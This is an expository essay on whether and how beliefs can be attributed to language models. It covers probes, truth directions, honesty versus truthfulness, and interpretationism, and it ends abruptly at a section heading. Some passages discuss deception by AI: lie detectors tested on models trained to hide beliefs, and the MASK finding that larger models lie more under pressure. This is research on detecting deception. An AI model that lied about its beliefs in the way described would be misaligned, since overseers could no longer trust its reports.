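# Attributing beliefs and truthfulness to language models, and whether the attribution is unique

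## What it takes to say that a model believes something

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. People who use or study them often say that a model believes the bug is in the parser, or that it knows an answer is wrong and gives it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have when they take something to be the case, such as that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Few people object to ascribing a belief of that sort to a neighbour, but ascribing one to a model raises two difficulties. There may be nothing inside the program that deserves to be called a belief, and if there is, it may be unclear which belief it is.

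Some arguments about the safety of AI systems depend on what it takes to say that a model believes something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give an example in *Did you lie?*, the claim that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They tested four lie detectors and concluded that current detectors cannot support claims that strong.

### From text to activations

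Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a non-technical description of how a language model processes text. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "The city of Paris is in" the vector for the last word picks up information from "Paris". Then a small neural network updates each vector separately. A token's *activation* at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there.

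After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. At this point a good model gives "France" a high probability and "banana" almost none. To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the computation again.

In a language model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. The activation at "Paris" therefore cannot reflect which country the sentence names later. Anything the model computes about the whole sentence must be represented at its last word or later, so researchers look for it there.

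Activations change with every text, while the weights are fixed numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer transforms its input. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, passage after passage, to make the token that actually comes next in the text slightly more probable. In fine-tuning, further adjustments favour the answers that human raters prefer.

Neither stage of training aims directly at truth, and some sceptics conclude that a system that only predicts the next word cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction rather than true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many domains. A language model could therefore have beliefs, but finding out whether a given model has anything like them requires examining that model.

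### Reading activations and changing them

Inspection usually starts with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes only the model's activations as input and learns to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a very simple probe. They filled in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries, ran the sentences through LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, and recorded the activation at each full stop. If μ⁺ is the average activation for the true sentences and μ⁻ the average for the false ones, the difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ points from the false group towards the true one. For a new sentence with activation x, the probe computes σ(θ·x). The dot product measures how far x lies along θ, and the logistic function σ maps this to a number between 0 and 1.

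Researchers call such a line a *truth direction* if true and false statements separate along it. This separation doesn't guarantee that the line represents truth.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones, as would happen if it actually tracked how closely two names are associated and was tested on sentences containing "not". Cooney and colleagues cite a lie detector from 2023 with an AUROC of 0.76, so it ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. AUROC measures only ranking, so using a probe as an alarm also requires choosing a threshold, which can be done wrongly. One well-known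 probe had a reported catch rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the catch rate fell to 73.2% after the code that set its threshold was corrected.

A good score shows that the activations carry information, but not whether the model uses it, so researchers also change activations and watch the output. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two worked examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced single activations with the corresponding ones from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Swaps at a few positions, including the end of the sentence, moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE.

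*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the best-known case, in which researchers amplified a direction linked to the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. Adding a truth direction, θ, while a model processes a false sentence uses the same technique.

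### Whether it is a belief, and in what

Philosophers call the object of a belief a *proposition*. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. A *propositional attitude* is a state directed at a proposition. Maria may hope, fear, doubt or believe that the train is late, and these are four different attitudes toward the same proposition.

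Chalmers argues that anyone who interprets an AI system needs to identify both the proposition it represents and its attitude toward that proposition, such as belief or desire. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the full proposition isn't enough either, because a lending system that believes that banks often refuse loans to a certain group differs greatly from one that has those refusals as its goal.

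Attributing a belief to a model raises two questions. The attitude question is whether the model's state is a belief at all, rather than a goal, a supposition made for the sake of argument, or a pattern that the rest of the system doesn't use. The content question is which proposition the model believes. That proposition is the belief's *content*, and it determines the conditions under which the belief is true.

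Most answers to the attitude question depend on the role a state plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which a stored representation of a proposition is a belief only if it is available for inference and planning. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* applies this idea to models by proposing that we list the typical roles of belief, desire and intention, then classify a state by the one role it fits. Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for belief. Interpretationists put less weight on inner states and hold that a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour.

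It also matters where one looks for a model's beliefs. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep, and sometimes they actively judge that it is. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, lasting beliefs would be in the weights and active judgments in the activations. A probe on activations can detect only the judgments.

The basic tool for the content question is an *interpretation function*, a rule that assigns propositions to internal states. Suppose a model is in state s when it reaches the end of "The city of Paris is in France." One function assigns s the proposition that Paris is in France, while another assigns it the proposition that most people think Paris is in France. If most people placed some city in the wrong country, a model in the state corresponding to that mistaken claim would hold a false belief under the first function and a true one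 under the second.

Evidence about attitude is not always evidence about content. The Toronto swap is evidence about attitude because it shows that later stages of the computation use the activation. It is only weak evidence about content, because "Toronto" presumably appears in print with "Canada" more often than "Chicago" does, and a state that carried only this association could have had the same effect.

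### Quasi-belief

Discussions of what models believe tend to stall over the word "belief". In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, the speaker replaces "beliefs" with "probability distribution", then with "belief-like representation" and "risk representations", and the audience objects every time.

The term "quasi-belief", from Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, leaves open whether a system really has beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if an appropriate scheme of interpretation makes sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing p. Interpretationists offer this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief, so someone who denies that models have minds can still agree that they have quasi-beliefs.

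Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it carries a map of the flat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds this too permissive, because ELIZA, a primitive chatbot of the 1960s, would also have quasi-desires, and the term doesn't help explain how a modern model differs from ELIZA. Here Congdon is faulting the term for leaving out something Chalmers left out on purpose. Congdon's other objection is stronger. A single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and a state that reverses with the prompt explains little. Chalmers partly concedes this in his paper on propositional interpretability, where he says that when a model's verdict depends on the prompt, the model has no stable belief, though it may have a belief relative to the context.

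Some experimental work now also leaves open whether models have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether beliefs elicited from a model predict its choices in one-shot decision problems, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything.

However, a quasi-belief still needs a specified content, because it is a quasi-belief *that p*. Its definition depends on "an appropriate scheme of interpretation", so if two schemes fit the behaviour equally well, it is still just as hard to say which proposition the model quasi-believes.

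### Honest and truthful

Belief also marks the line between two virtues that people often run together. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define them by conditions that must hold for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model whose developers have fine-tuned it to state that the sky is green. The statement is false, so the model is not truthful. Whether it is honest depends on what the training did. If the model still believes that the sky is blue, it is lying. If the training also changed its belief, it is honest but wrong. The training may also have taught the model to produce the statement without expressing any belief about the sky, in which case the model is neither honest nor, strictly, a liar.

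Evans and colleagues worry particularly about systems that are honest but deluded. Training that rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood gives a system an incentive to believe the falsehood. They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard partly for this reason, and partly because people can check a statement against the facts without first working out what the system believes.

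Anyone who measures a model's honesty has to decide what the model believes, if only by convention. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt presses it to lie. They then apply pressure and see whether the model contradicts that answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These were the models of early 2025, and later ones may differ.

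Because lying depends on belief, to test a lie detector Cooney and colleagues needed to know what a model believes, but finding that out is already a kind of lie detection. As a workaround, they used models that stated a hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. Detectors that rely on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.81–0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but 0.50–0.65 on lies instilled by training.

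### Three ways an attribution can fail to be unique

Suppose a probe fires on "The city of Paris is in France", and its maker claims that the model represents truth. The sentence is true, but it is also likely as a piece of text, it joins two closely associated names, most people believe it, and geographers accept it. These are *truth-like properties*, which often coincide with truth but are distinct from it. The probe could be detecting any of them instead of truth. The maker may be unable to single out truth for any of three reasons, which call for different remedies.

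The mildest kind of non-uniqueness is *underdetermination*, where the evidence so far fits several attributions but more evidence could decide between them. In the city sentences of Marks and Tegmark, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that the model assigns to the text, so a probe for likely wording would look like a probe for truth. Negated sentences can separate the two. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, yet "France" is still the most likely country to complete it, and on negated city sentences the correlation turns to −0.63. A probe that still labels false sentences like this one as true was tracking likelihood or association. Herrmann and Levinstein report such a test on probes that other researchers had published in 2023. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once negations were introduced.

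Testing a probe on negated sentences doesn't rule out that it tracks "most people believe it" rather than truth, since most people also reject the negation of a sentence they believe. Ruling this out requires sentences on which popular opinion is wrong and the truth is known. Such sentences are even scarcer for "accepted by the scientific community", because experimenters usually know the truth from the community's verdict. This is a serious practical obstacle, but as long as some observation would distinguish the rival interpretations, the maker of the probe only lacks evidence.

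*Indeterminacy* is worse because all the facts fit several attributions, and nothing makes one of them the correct one. The idea comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued for it in the case of translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* states his thesis as the claim that a sentence always has alternative translations and nothing objective in the world can decide which is right. *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003) reports that he held there is a fact of the matter in physics but not in translation. On his view, a translator with two manuals that fit equally well is not ignorant of anything, unlike a physicist who cannot choose between two theories.

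What the Paris probe detects could still be indeterminate even if researchers knew every weight and activation, the whole training text and the outcome of every possible intervention. One interpretation function assigns to the state s the proposition that Paris is in France. A rival function assigns the proposition that the written record, carefully weighed, places Paris in France. A model whose only contact with the world is text could be in s whenever the record supports the sentence. The two functions therefore disagree about whether the state is correct only where the entire record is mistaken. In that case, the first counts s as an error about geography, and the second counts it as a correct reading of the record. Running the probe again couldn't settle which function is right, because it would show only that s occurs, which both functions accept.

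Philosophers disagree about whether something else, such as the history of the training or the purpose the state serves, can decide between attributions that fit equally well. Chalmers notes that theories on which use fixes content often leave many indeterminacies. But Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and suspects there is not very much of it.

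*Plurality* means that several truth-like properties are each well defined, and none especially deserves our interest. It would remain even if we had all the evidence and every state had one definite content. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued this about human beliefs, saying that truth is one property among many and that people who value it need to give a reason. Suppose that one probe tracks exactly whether a statement is true, and another tracks exactly whether geographers accept it. Both fire on "The city of Paris is in France", and we know what each one measures. We would still need a reason to want the first probe, since the second would work just as well for running a geography quiz. A team that wanted a warning when the geographers were wrong would have a reason, but it would come from the team's purposes and not from further readings of the model.

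More data can therefore resolve underdetermination but not indeterminacy. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. If two interpretations both fit the results of every test so far, a better test may distinguish them, or no such test may exist.

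## The view that belief is an internal representation with a certain job

The most direct way to justify saying that a model believes something would be to find the belief inside it. This approach assumes a view that philosophers call representationalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defines believing that P as having an internal vehicle, such as a pattern of activations, that has P as its content and has the right causal powers. A state does the job of a belief by having these causal powers. For example, if a state makes someone who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella and call off the picnic, it is doing the job of a belief that it is raining.

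Herrmann and Levinstein develop a detailed version of this view for language models. They look for what they call an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, so that the tag helps determine what the model writes. They don't claim that models have such a mechanism, but they think it would not be very useful to describe models as having beliefs if they lack one.

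### Why look inside

Decision theorists usually measure beliefs from the outside. To find out whether Maria thinks rain tomorrow is more likely than snow, we can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. To find her exact degree of belief, or *credence*, we can pay her by a formula called the Brier score. She announces a number x between 0 and 1, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is p, she expects to earn

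p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

The derivative of her expected earnings with respect to x is 2(p − x), so they peak at x = p, when she announces what she really thinks.

This works because Maria wants money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account. It isn't clear that models have preferences at all, and decision theory reconstructs beliefs and desires from preferences. Asking a model what it believes is no substitute. Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023), argues that a model asked about its beliefs probably doesn't consult its own activations and instead gives whatever answer its training favours.

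Researchers can read every weight and activation in a language model, alter any of them and see what changes, which nobody can do with a human brain. They can also start every trial from the same state, so the model has no memory of the last one. With people, we have plenty of behaviour to go on but little access to the internals. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the reverse is true of models. Their argument is about where the evidence is, and they accept that on many theories a creature can have beliefs without any internal representation of truth.

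Looking inside a model also has a practical use. Suppose a company has a model interview job applicants, recommend some of them and explain its choices. The model might rely on an applicant's race while writing a reasonable-sounding explanation that doesn't mention it. Only the model's internals would show this discrepancy directly.

Part of this case is out of date, because Herrmann and Levinstein were describing models that do no long-term planning and only output text. Developers now also run models as agents that pursue goals over many steps. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that for highly capable models, a single degree of belief inferred from their outputs helps to predict how they will respond to new prompts. Behaviour is therefore better evidence than it was, but being able to examine a model's internals is as much of an advantage as before.

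### The objection that models only predict text

One objection is that a system trained to predict text cannot track truth. If that were right, there would be no point in searching its activations for a truth tag. In one well-known version of the objection, Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of words without reference to meaning. In another, Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model on its own knows nothing in the proper sense, since predicting sequences is basically all it does. He allowed that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but someone who says Wikipedia "knows" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech.

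Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. They give the example of an investor, who may care only about profit. It would be absurd to infer that she has no beliefs about the companies she buys, since she needs those beliefs to make the profit. Similarly, a model that has to continue "The train left Prague at nine and took four hours, so it arrived at" will predict better if it can work out when the train arrived.

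The rebuttal shows only that a text predictor *could* track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves cite evolutionary models in which creatures do better by misperceiving what is at stake in a game, and others in which forming beliefs brings no advantage. Text prediction looks like a mixed case, since knowing the facts helps a model predict the next line of an encyclopedia, but knowing what flat-earthers say helps it predict the next post on a flat-earth forum. Training on both could lead a model to track truth, writers' opinions, or both separately. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, which seems right.

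Attributing the bad argument to Shanahan without qualification would also be unfair. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies having meant the remark about prediction reductively and describes the project as one about the use and misuse of words. Bender and Shanahan also share a worry that the rebuttal does not resolve, which is that a system might keep track of something *like* truth without having any model of the world. Its internal states might then not be the kind of thing that can be true or false.

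A more specific sceptical view is that a language model is a giant look-up table, with nothing inside it that could do a belief's job. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues against this from two experiments. In one, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then retrained it with a quarter of the possible games missing and tested it on ordinary games, and 99.98% of its moves were legal. A table of memorised games would have had no entries for the missing ones. Probes could also read the state of the board from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7% according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024).

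In the other experiment, researchers gave a model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. This rose to 36% when they rotated the whole colour space, which made every pair new but kept the relations between colours the same, and fell to 13% when they shuffled the pairs randomly. Neither experiment concerns the truth of sentences, but they make it hard to maintain that prediction only ever produces memorised text inside a model.

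### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation. They want the representation to play the role of belief in the model and to help people interpret the model.

*Accuracy* requires that what a probe decodes from the representation be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. If the representation were often wrong and the model still performed well, something else would have to explain its performance. The criterion applies only to settled questions, so a test set can't include "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though we might want to know what a model thinks about them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies the same four criteria to representations of emotion in models,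 finds no counterpart to accuracy, because there is no fact for such a representation to be correct about. Accuracy is required only of states that are meant to fit the world.

A representation can pass this test without being a belief. If the data include only settled claims, the representation may track a property that closely matches truth on those claims, such as acceptance by scientists. A probe may also extract correct answers from a model's activations that aren't what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong, so his relative makes excellent forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts derive entirely from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, and he keeps buying stocks based on his own.

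*Coherence* requires the representation to be consistent and to extend to logical combinations of sentences. If a model's credence that Paris is in France is 0.9, its credence that Paris is not in France should be about 0.1. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup". A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them. Without some coherence, we couldn't say how the model takes the world to be. If a probe found that a model accepted "Seven is larger than two" but rejected "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", it would be unclear what the model believed about the two numbers.

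Coherence is attractive partly because we can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Because coherence doesn't depend on the facts, it cannot single out truth. We could assign 1 to every sentence that is true in a possible world where Paris is in Italy and everything else is as much like our world as possible, and 0 to every other sentence. These values would obey the laws of logic and probability, but they would assign 1 to the false sentence "Paris is in Italy."

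*Uniformity* requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work across different subjects. A representation that worked for comparing numbers but not for locating cities would fail, and so would one that used a single line in activation space but reversed its direction from topic to topic. Uniformity matters because we have to develop probes on questions whose answers we know, but want to use them on questions whose answers we don't. When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, there was weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Uniformity alone also does little to show that a representation is a belief, since a model might well represent along one line whether a sentence is in French, whatever the sentence is about.

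*Use* requires that the model tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output. Herrmann and Levinstein explain this with an imaginary case. You tell the model that you are leaving the house, that it is raining and that you don't want to get wet, and ask whether you should bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella because it will keep you dry. Researchers then locate the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry", which lies far along the truth direction, push it towards falsity and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, on the grounds that it offers at least some temporary protection, that is evidence of use.

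The example is a good test because the prompt never asks whether umbrellas keep people dry. The altered state can change the recommendation only by combining with a goal and with what the model has stored about newspapers, which is how beliefs work. A representation tied only to the words "true" and "false" would leave the recommendation unchanged. A newspaper is also a sensible choice for someone who still wants to stay dry but no longer believes that umbrellas work. If the push had merely damaged the model, we might expect gibberish, and if it had reversed the goal, an apple would have been a suitable answer.

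Models also use many representations that aren't beliefs. If we edit the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are", but the representation of grammatical number isn't a belief. We also don't yet have a general test for the role that belief should play. More true beliefs would help a model whether it aims to inform us or to deceive us, but the effects on what we read would be opposite. We can't say in advance what a change of belief should do to a model's output without knowing the rest of its algorithm.

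### Harding's criteria for representation

The criteria have a close relative in an account of representation more generally. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when a pattern of activations represents a property Z of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and proposes three criteria:

- Information: the activations bear information about Z.
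- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding turns each of these into a test. The information that activations h carry about Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once we know h. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a low enough loss guarantees that the activations carry at least some amount of information about Z. To test use, researchers alter an activation so that good probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties keep roughly the same predictions. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. To test misrepresentation, they push the activation towards the correct value of Z and check whether the output improves.

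Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, we can test this by editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the suggestion is right, BERT should then give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy criterion to Harding's information criterion, and their use criterion to hers. They consider Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, redundant for belief, because anything that can tag a sentence as true can also tag a false sentence as true. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no equivalent in Harding's list. Harding offers her three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

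Yetman would drop the misrepresentation requirement for a different reason. Harding includes it because misrepresenting something should explain failure, as representing it correctly explains success. But success also depends on how a system uses a representation. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto who lines up the compass rose backwards will get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. This also raises some doubt about Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for requiring accuracy, though they need only the weaker claim that true beliefs usually help.

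Yetman also complains that their criterion of use is too vague. He would require that the state be a cause in the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and that the behaviour it supports persist when circumstances change slightly. He also objects to judging representation one task at a time, as Harding does, because a map of Toronto should help with any journey across the city. It is reasonable to demand the same of belief. A model that has stopped believing that umbrellas keep people dry should also give different packing advice and treat a guest who arrives soaked under one as less surprising. The umbrella test would be much more convincing if the change appeared in all these responses.

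### Whether the interpreter's needs can settle a fact about the model

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a "pragmatic" requirement, meant to ensure that a representation is useful "for us", and they say that what counts as high uniformity depends on the techniques available. Suppose two laboratories study the same model. One has only simple probes, finds a different truth direction for every topic, and reports low uniformity. The other can predict the direction from the topic, so its method works on every topic and it reports high uniformity. If uniformity were part of what makes a state a belief, improving the probe would bring the model closer to having beliefs, even though the model itself had not changed.

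Requiring accuracy raises a similar problem. Suppose developers train a model on expertly fabricated text, and it draws sensible but mostly false conclusions. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones might be more appealing from a purely philosophical standpoint, and might suit models trained on specially curated data. They prefer accuracy mainly because it is easier to test and does more to explain success. Those are good reasons to use accuracy as a test, but not to conclude that the deceived model believes nothing.

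They reply that all four criteria come in degrees, and that the better a representation satisfies them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. This deals with borderline cases, and in fairness they never promised a sharp line. But how well a representation satisfies the criteria still depends on the interpreter, whereas a room's temperature, which also comes in degrees, doesn't change when someone invents a better thermometer.

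A better defence would separate what makes a state a belief from how we find one. Accuracy on settled questions is a sensible way to start looking, and Herrmann and Levinstein describe true beliefs as a starting point for detecting false ones. Uniformity can become a claim about the model if we ask whether its *later layers* use the tag on a sentence about cities in the same way as the tag on a sentence about numbers. Harding already treats probes as stand-ins for how the rest of the system might decode an activation. On this version, the two laboratories would be asking the same question, and at most one of them would have the right answer. The drawback is that a model could have a uniform representation of truth that we had no means of reading, which Herrmann and Levinstein would not count as one that can fruitfully play the role of belief. That drawback seems acceptable for a claim about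 the model.

This view leaves open which job a representation must do to count as a belief. *AI Wellbeing* points out that a philosopher who defines belief by behavioural and cognitive dispositions may attribute beliefs to systems that a philosopher who takes the definition from human psychology would not. Herrmann and Levinstein draw their criteria from decision theory and everyday explanations of action. Someone with a more demanding standard could still deny that a model meeting those criteria has beliefs.

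### Whether the criteria settle what the model believes

If a model had a state that met all four criteria well, we would have good grounds for saying that the state does a belief's job, but we might still not know its content. Such a state is no longer far-fetched. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reports support for use, moderate coherence, and uniformity when the probes' training data are diverse.

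Together, the criteria rule out some candidates. Accuracy eliminates truth at a world in which Paris is in Italy. Coherence eliminates the property of being true and easy to verify online, because neither "the number of stars is even" nor "the number of stars is odd" has that property, so their values don't add up to 1. But the criteria don't eliminate truth at a possible world that agrees with ours on every claim researchers can check and differs over whether the number of stars is even. Truth at that world is coherent, and it is as accurate as actual truth on any dataset anyone could label. It is also just as uniform, and the model's advice, such as whether to bring an umbrella, would be the same.

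That rival is unlikely to worry anyone, but there are more natural ones. One is that the state represents what the written record supports. If experimenters push the state towards falsity, the model should still switch to the newspaper, because a system that relies on the record would give up on umbrellas once the record seemed to count against them. The experiment would therefore have the same result under both interpretations.

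Harding anticipates this kind of result. She allows that if researchers can't alter what the activations carry about either of two properties without also altering what they carry about the other, it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent. But if researchers fail only because their tools are too crude, the evidence merely underdetermines which property it is.

Herrmann and Levinstein concentrate on the truth-tracking and action-guiding sides of belief, and deliberately leave aside how a model's states come to refer to things in the world. Yetman is similarly neutral on whether models represent features of text or of the world beyond it. The obvious objection to the world with the different number of stars is that nothing in the model's training connected it to such a world. This is a good objection, but it appeals to the model's history, which is not among the four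 criteria. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, looks to structure instead. If relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among things in the world, and the model succeeds at a task because it exploits this match, the states could be about those things. Williams considers it a live empirical possibility that models trained only on text meet this condition.

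## The view that belief is whatever best predicts behaviour

People ascribed beliefs to one another from what they said and did long before they knew about neurons. *Interpretationism* holds that to have beliefs is to be interpretable in this way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes a 2025 formulation by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires predicts its actions sufficiently well. An internal truth tag may explain why the hypothesis succeeds, but on this view a system can have beliefs without one.

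Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt this view for practical reasons. In their example, a programmer decides that Gemini, Google's model, is confused because it thinks the project uses one Python tool when it uses another. The programmer corrects this in the prompt and tries again. The programmer attributed the false belief without effort or access to activations, and knew from it what to change.

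### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

In 1973 Donald Davidson asked what evidence would allow someone to interpret a speaker without already knowing anything about the speaker's language or beliefs. Quine had earlier imagined a translator in the same position. Interpretation is hard here because beliefs and meanings depend on each other. Suppose a stranger looks out of the window and says "Il pleut." If we knew that he believed it was raining, we could guess what the words meant, and if we knew what the words meant, we could tell what he believed, but at the start we know neither.

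Under the *principle of charity*, the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters and that his beliefs, desires and actions mostly make sense together. If he says "Il pleut" whenever it rains and then reaches for an umbrella, she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. If she took it to mean that the sky is clear, she would have to suppose that he is wrong about the weather whenever it rains and that he likes to carry an umbrella when the sky is clear.

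David Lewis restated the problem in 1974, using a man he called Karl. The task is to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, starting with every physical fact about him but no knowledge of his mind. Chalmers points out that Lewis's interpreter can use facts about Karl's brain, whereas Davidson's can use only behaviour.

According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, Lewis also changed the question from what evidence an interpreter needs to how physical facts determine what someone believes. The paper argues that the limits of human observers shouldn't limit what a creature can think. We can't see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but that is no reason to deny that bees perceive ultraviolet colours.

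In Daniel Dennett's version, we take the *intentional stance* toward a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his 1981 claim that if this works well, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Smith and colleagues describe the method as a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two helps us infer the third. For example, if a dog wants the sausages on a table and believes that nobody is watching, we can guess that it will take them.

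We can infer beliefs from desires and actions, but with language models we often lack clear evidence of either. We know roughly what a dog wants, but a model's preferences are so uncertain that we have to guess at its desires and beliefs together. Smith and colleagues add that in plain conversation a model only produces text, so we can't check whether its other actions contradict what it says.

### Why the interpreter has to assume rationality

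Interpretation would be empty without charity because, as Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, any behaviour makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. For example, we could explain why a man walks into the sea in his suit by supposing that he believes the sea is a tailor's shop. Predictability isn't enough for belief either, since a clock is highly predictable and believes nothing. Wilder concludes that we need some standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances, even though no real agent fully meets it.

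Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are bound to fall short of any such standard, because the probabilities we get by prompting a next-word predictor are guaranteed to be incoherent. This leaves the model open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the chance of no rain at 0.5. By those probabilities, a fair price is 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A model that bought both at those prices would spend $1.10 and get back exactly $1.

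An interpretationist can accept this result. The 2025 definition requires only that the hypothesis of rationality predict behaviour sufficiently well, and people's probabilities are incoherent too. Whether the definition applies to a model depends on how far the model departs from the ideal, which we have to measure.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may be arational too, because its internal states need only help it match the training data, whether or not they are true. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can change this. An interpretationist would instead say that if treating a model as rational predicts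 its behaviour well, it has beliefs and the norms apply to them. Better predictions can't settle that disagreement, because Hofweber and colleagues are concerned with what produces the behaviour.

### Thought logging

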